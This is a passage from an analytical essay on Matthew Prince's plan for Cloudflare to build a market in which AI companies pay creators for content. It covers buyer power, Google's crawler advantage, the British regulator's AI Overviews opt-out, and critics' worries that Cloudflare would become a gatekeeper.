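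The Monetization Gateway is broader. In *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, Lohe (2026) says it will let Cloudflare's customers charge for web pages, data and software tools. Payment will be in stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the value of a currency such as the dollar. Lohe's sample prices include a few cents for a web search. Card payments have never worked well for such small amounts because collecting the money can cost more than the sale is worth.

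The Gateway also opened to a limited group in September. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) names Ceramic.ai, Stocktwits (a social network for investors) and Cloudflare's own AI service as the first sellers. None is a newspaper or a research group. Software companies already charge by the request, so they may be the easiest customers to start with.

It is hard to tell how much money has reached creators through any of this. In his opening remarks on Cloudflare's results for the second quarter of 2026, transcribed in Statementdog's *Cloudflare, Inc. (NET) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Prince reported revenue of $696.1 million. He mentioned the Gateway and a research pilot with OpenAI, which he hoped would help creators and AI companies thrive together, but he gave no total for payments to creators.

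Cloudflare (2026) described its work with OpenAI in October as a way to find useful content and make fewer wasted requests. According to *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI pays for part of this. It is buying hints for its crawler about when pages have changed, which is different from paying the pages' authors.

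## Why Prince wants many buyers, and who would hold power in such a market

Ceramic.ai and You.com are a very small start on the market Prince has in mind. In autumn 2025 he described potentially thousands of AI companies buying content from thousands of media businesses and millions of small ones, according to *Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince is pushing UK regulator to unbundle Google's search*.

With many possible buyers, a writer who gets a poor offer can go elsewhere instead of having to accept it or stop writing. Because each AI company would score content by its own method, an article that OpenAI undervalues might score well with Anthropic. Small AI companies would pay less than big ones, which would help new buyers enter the market. No single owner would decide what people can know. If one company did not tell its users about its own failings, they could read about them through a competitor.

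### An invented example of buyer power

Suppose a report costs 80 to produce and is worth 30 to each of five AI companies. The table compares three ways of paying for it.

| Arrangement | Writer receives | Writer's gain after costs | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five non-exclusive sales at 20 | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| One exclusive sale at 30 | 30 | Loss of 50, so no report | 0 |
| One employer serving all five companies' users | 80 | 0 | 70 |

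The report gets written under both the first and third arrangements, and the total gain is 70 in each. A single employer can therefore pay for knowledge, but it keeps the whole gain and chooses the subject. If the report is about the employer, the employer may decide that a gain of 70 isn't worth the embarrassment.

With five buyers at 20 each, the writer can turn down one bad offer and still break even. With three buyers, the writer has to charge each about 27 to break even. Two buyers would pay at most 60 between them, which is less than the report costs to produce.

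More buyers do not necessarily push the price up. A writer who sells a copy to OpenAI can still sell one to Anthropic, so the two companies aren't bidding against each other. Once the writer has spent the 80, each buyer can offer 5, knowing the writer is better off taking it than getting nothing. Prince's shared pool would avoid this haggling if every company had to pay a fixed rate per user, but that would require someone to enforce payment.

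### Whether exclusive deals would bring back the silos

The exclusive sale fails in the example because exclusivity adds nothing to the report's value. In practice, exclusivity might attract customers from competitors, but the buyer would need to gain another 50 that way to cover the cost. That is plausible for a celebrity interview but very unlikely for a report on a water board.

An exclusive window could also work if the report kept enough of its value after the window ended. If the first buyer paid 30 for a week's head start and the other four then paid 15 each, the writer would receive 90. If those four paid only 10 each, the writer would receive 70, which would not cover the report's cost.

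Windows are harder to reconcile with Prince's fear of silos. He told Stratechery that people will choose an AI service for its access to whatever they particularly care about. If most people pay for only one, as he expects, a cricket fan and a biologist could each lack the other's best sources until the window closed. Creators would still be freer than under patronage, since they could sell their next piece to someone else.

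Direct deals between large firms carry a different risk. A non-exclusive contract with OpenAI lets a newspaper sell to a start-up too, but the start-up may not be able to afford it, and a small paper may never get a meeting with OpenAI. If most of the money moves through such deals, as Prince expects, much of the market will have only a handful of buyers, and a report that needs four or five buyers may not find enough.

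Paul Keller, policy director of the think tank Open Future, argues in *Abundance vs. Scarcity* (2026) that a market built on blocking access rewards whoever is big enough to enforce it, and will speed up concentration. He proposes a levy on commercial AI services to support the people and institutions that produce knowledge, while leaving their work open.

In principle, such a levy is close to Prince's pool of a dollar per user. The main difference is that a law would make companies pay, so sites wouldn't need to block anyone. Some public body would then have to divide the money, which would also give it some power over what people write. Keller concedes that a levy looks like "a distant possibility at best".

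### Google's crawler

Prince regards Google as the main obstacle to his market. Its crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both ordinary search results and AI features such as AI Overviews. For years, a site that wanted to keep its pages out of the AI features also had to leave Google's search results, which hardly any site can do without.

Google therefore gets for free what Prince wants other companies to buy. He said "That's not fair" of asking OpenAI or Anthropic to pay under those conditions (Edwards, 2025, *Cloudflare CEO says Google is abusing its monopoly in search*). In June 2026 he told Axios that the other companies would be willing to pay if Google had to.

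This can't be the whole explanation, because some AI companies were already paying. OpenAI had signed contracts with publishers, and Amazon had agreed to pay The New York Times, before any regulator acted on Google's crawler. Google was also paying Reddit. Free access for Google gives its competitors a reason to pay less and a good excuse not to pay small sites at all.

Google told Edwards that its referral traffic was stable from year to year, that it was trying to send sites more high-quality clicks, and that sites could opt out of AI crawling without losing referrals or advertising. The last claim was only partly right at the time, because a setting called Google-Extended let sites keep their pages out of Gemini without leaving search but did not cover AI Overviews. Prince also blurred the distinction between Gemini and AI Overviews when he said that refusing Gemini put a site's search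 ranking at risk.

In January 2026 Cloudflare published data on how much of the web each crawler reaches. In *Google's AI advantage*, Palmieri and Hufnagel counted the different pages each crawler fetched successfully over two months. Prince gave another set of multiples, reported in The Decoder's *Google gathers triple OpenAI's AI data through its search monopoly*.

| Google's access compared with | Prince's multiple | Palmieri and Hufnagel's multiple |
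|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.2 | 1.76 |
| Anthropic | 4.8 | 1.70 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 2.99 |
| Microsoft | 4.6 | 3.26 |

Both sets of figures come from Cloudflare and put Google well ahead, but Prince's figure for Anthropic is almost three times his colleagues'. The lower figures are safer to use because Palmieri and Hufnagel say what they counted. They also found that Googlebot saw 167 times as many pages as the crawler of Perplexity, one of the smaller buyers that a market like Prince's needs.

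Cloudflare probably caused some of this gap. Palmieri and Hufnagel report that nearly seven times as many sites used Cloudflare's blocking tool against popular AI crawlers as against Googlebot and Microsoft's Bingbot. Every site that blocks OpenAI but admits Google adds to Google's lead. Until Google faces the same restrictions, the scarcity Prince wants for his market helps Google, the company he most wants to restrain.

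### The prediction about AI Overviews

In September 2025, Prince offered Ben Thompson a bet that Google would let publishers opt out of AI Overviews within 12 months. He expected Google to do it voluntarily, and said that if it didn't, several regulators would be happy to force it to.

He was right about the date, with only days to spare. On August 31, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* that Google was extending its new control to site owners worldwide after a few months of gradual release.

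Whether Google acted voluntarily is less clear. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, gave Google a special legal status that allowed the CMA to set rules for its search business. The CMA proposed an opt-out in January 2026, and Google announced in March that it was developing one. On June 3 the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) made the opt-out compulsory. The rule covers only what Google shows to users in Britain, so Google did choose to offer the opt-out elsewhere. But it also had to consider the European Commission, which in December 2025 opened an investigation into whether Google was treating publishers unfairly and disadvantaging competing AI developers, as DW reported.

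The British rule also covers the training of Google's models and bars Google from lowering a site's search ranking for opting out. Google has nine months to comply fully. According to PPC Land, Google told the CMA that controls for individual pages were feasible but would take the full nine months.

Cloudflare had wanted Google to go beyond an opt-out and run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that a site could refuse to hand over a page for AI at all. Under an opt-out, Google still collects the page, and the publisher has to trust Google not to misuse the copy. Google called separate crawlers an extreme remedy that would disrupt search.

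The CMA agreed that separate crawlers could work equally well but thought they would cost much more. When publishers pointed out that Google already runs several crawlers, the CMA answered that the others are tiny compared with Googlebot. Googlebot did about half of all web crawling in May 2025, and Google's other crawlers together did less than 8 percent.

An opt-out does not oblige Google to pay publishers. The CMA expects it to strengthen their position in negotiations, but it also thought that letting publishers withdraw from training would do little harm to the quality of Google's AI, partly because Google already has such a large index. If so, threatening to withdraw from training gives a publisher little bargaining power.

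Saying no may also cost the publisher money. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, cites a report that Google had threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. If the report is accurate, Google was using its power as a buyer, since publishers that refused to give it their work for free would lose the chance to sell it to Google.

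Cloudflare tried to force the issue itself in July 2026 by announcing a change under which a site that blocked AI training could also end up blocking Googlebot from September 15 (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare's AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot*). Suganthan called this a trap in *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults*, because site owners who thought they were only refusing AI training could drop out of Google.

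On September 15 Cloudflare dropped its plan to block Googlebot on sites that refuse AI training. Sites that use Cloudflare can now refuse training through robots.txt, the file where a site states its requests to crawlers, and still let Googlebot visit for search. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple honour the request. Microsoft plans to do so for Bing from early 2027. Figures from Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, help to explain the decision. About 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, but fewer than 1 percent block search crawlers. Cloudflare could not credibly threaten Google with a boycott because its own customers would not join it.

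### Are AI models becoming commodities?

Prince's hope for thousands of buyers rests on his claim, made to Stratechery, that the algorithms behind AI services are "largely commodities" because the companies keep overtaking each other. If no company can stay ahead by having a better model, there should be room for many.

The leading AI models were close in ability in late 2026. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI ability. Within about a week, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's new model had roughly tied it. The best models that anyone can download and run were some months behind. A start-up could still use one of them to answer questions about restaurants in Park City, because access to this week's newspaper would matter more for that job than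 having the best model.

But a market in which two companies trade the lead is still concentrated. Even a commodity market can be expensive to enter, as petrol refining is. Prince said in 2025 that OpenAI was spending more than $10 billion a year on chips, which is as much as he hoped his shared pool would raise from the entire industry. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. A start-up can avoid these costs by building on someone else's model, but it still has to win users from companies that have hundreds of millions of them. Writers need buyers with revenue, so having many answer engines with only a few customers each would not help them much.

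Prince's premise also makes Google a bigger problem for him. If every company has an equally good model, the one with the best access to content should win, and he thinks Google has that access. In January 2026 he predicted that Google could "run away" with the AI race, according to Semafor's *CEO predicts 'next golden era' for content amid legacy media destruction* (2026).

Ten months later, Google had not taken a decisive lead in AI. The two companies at the top of Epoch AI's index saw far fewer web pages than Google, by Cloudflare's own count. Prince's prediction looks wrong so far for AI in general. He could still be right about news, because the index is a poor measure of how well a service covers recent events such as a local council meeting.

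### Cloudflare's interest in a crowded market

More AI companies would mean more customers for Cloudflare. Prince made a similar point about cloud computing to Stratechery, saying that Cloudflare has little to do if a business runs everything on Amazon's servers but becomes useful when the business has to connect several providers. The same would apply to content. Two AI companies and ten big publishers can negotiate directly, but a thousand AI companies and a million small sites would need either a billion separate contracts or an intermediary.

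Thompson suggested that the company in the middle could make a lot of money. Prince replied "Potentially", and said that if Cloudflare added value, it would capture some of that value, though others would compete for the job. Prince is open about this financial interest. He may still be right about buyer power, but he has less reason to promote a levy like Keller's, which could pay creators without Cloudflare's help.

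Several critics worry that Cloudflare would become a gatekeeper. Two essays in the online journal Tech Policy Press raise this concern, the first within days of Cloudflare's July 2025 announcement. Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, object that Cloudflare maintains the list of blocked AI crawlers and can change it alone. They ask whether a new crawler that competed with one of Cloudflare's partners might end up on the list, but give no example of this happening. They also claim that more than 82 percent of the web uses Cloudflare to detect bots, which can't be right if about 20 percent of sites use Cloudflare at all. The 82 percent is Cloudflare's share of the market for such protection. Radsch, in *Cloudflare Wades into the Battle Over AI Consent and Compensation*, thinks publishers gain control and a chance of payment, but is also concerned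 about Cloudflare's dominance.

Jordi Montes, a programmer whom Ingram quotes, has a related complaint about how Cloudflare handles AI agents, the programs that visit sites on a person's behalf. Cloudflare invites developers to register their agents so that it can mark them as trusted. Montes calls this an allowlist for the web run by one company, and wants an open system in which an agent can prove whom it works for without going through Cloudflare. As Ingram points out, Montes sells a payment service for agents, so he also has a commercial interest.

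Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, has made the same objection in stronger terms. Thompson told Prince that Tan had called Cloudflare part of an "axis of evil". Prince said he was confused by this and suggested that Tan might be an investor in Perplexity, then moved on to Perplexity's behaviour. Such an investment may explain Tan's tone, but pointing to it doesn't answer his objection.

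Ingram likes Prince and thinks his motives are mostly good, but worries that good motives are a weak safeguard. He recalls that Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment, after Prince had called such a step "dangerous" for an infrastructure company. Ingram has no sympathy for the forum, but he notes that people may disagree with Prince's next decision. Prince told Stratechery that Cloudflare had faced three major cases of this kind in 15 years and was due for another.

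Prince answers the charge of wanting too much power by saying "We're not an editor", since the AI companies would do the scoring. This is a fair reply to fears that Cloudflare would judge journalism, but most of his critics are worried about its power to decide which crawlers to block by default and what counts as training. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026), the post that announced the September retreat, introduces an "Accountable" designation for crawlers that serve both search and AI, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. These are three of the largest companies in the world, and they needed little help getting access to the web. A start-up with a similar crawler would depend on Cloudflare being equally accommodating.

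Hogg and Hwang would prefer an improved robots.txt, which any site can use and no company owns. Many crawlers ignore the file, so publishers asked Cloudflare for help. Still, Cloudflare used robots.txt when it needed a way to handle Google.

Cloudflare also has more power over AI companies than over publishers. A publisher that dislikes its rules can change the settings or move to another provider, but an AI company has to deal with Cloudflare wherever the pages it wants are behind Cloudflare's network. Google can still get its way, as the events of September showed. The small AI companies that Prince wants as buyers have much less bargaining power, so they would gain the most from outside rules on how Cloudflare treats them. Washington Monthly (2026) argues that Cloudflare's tools could help journalism if they are properly regulated.
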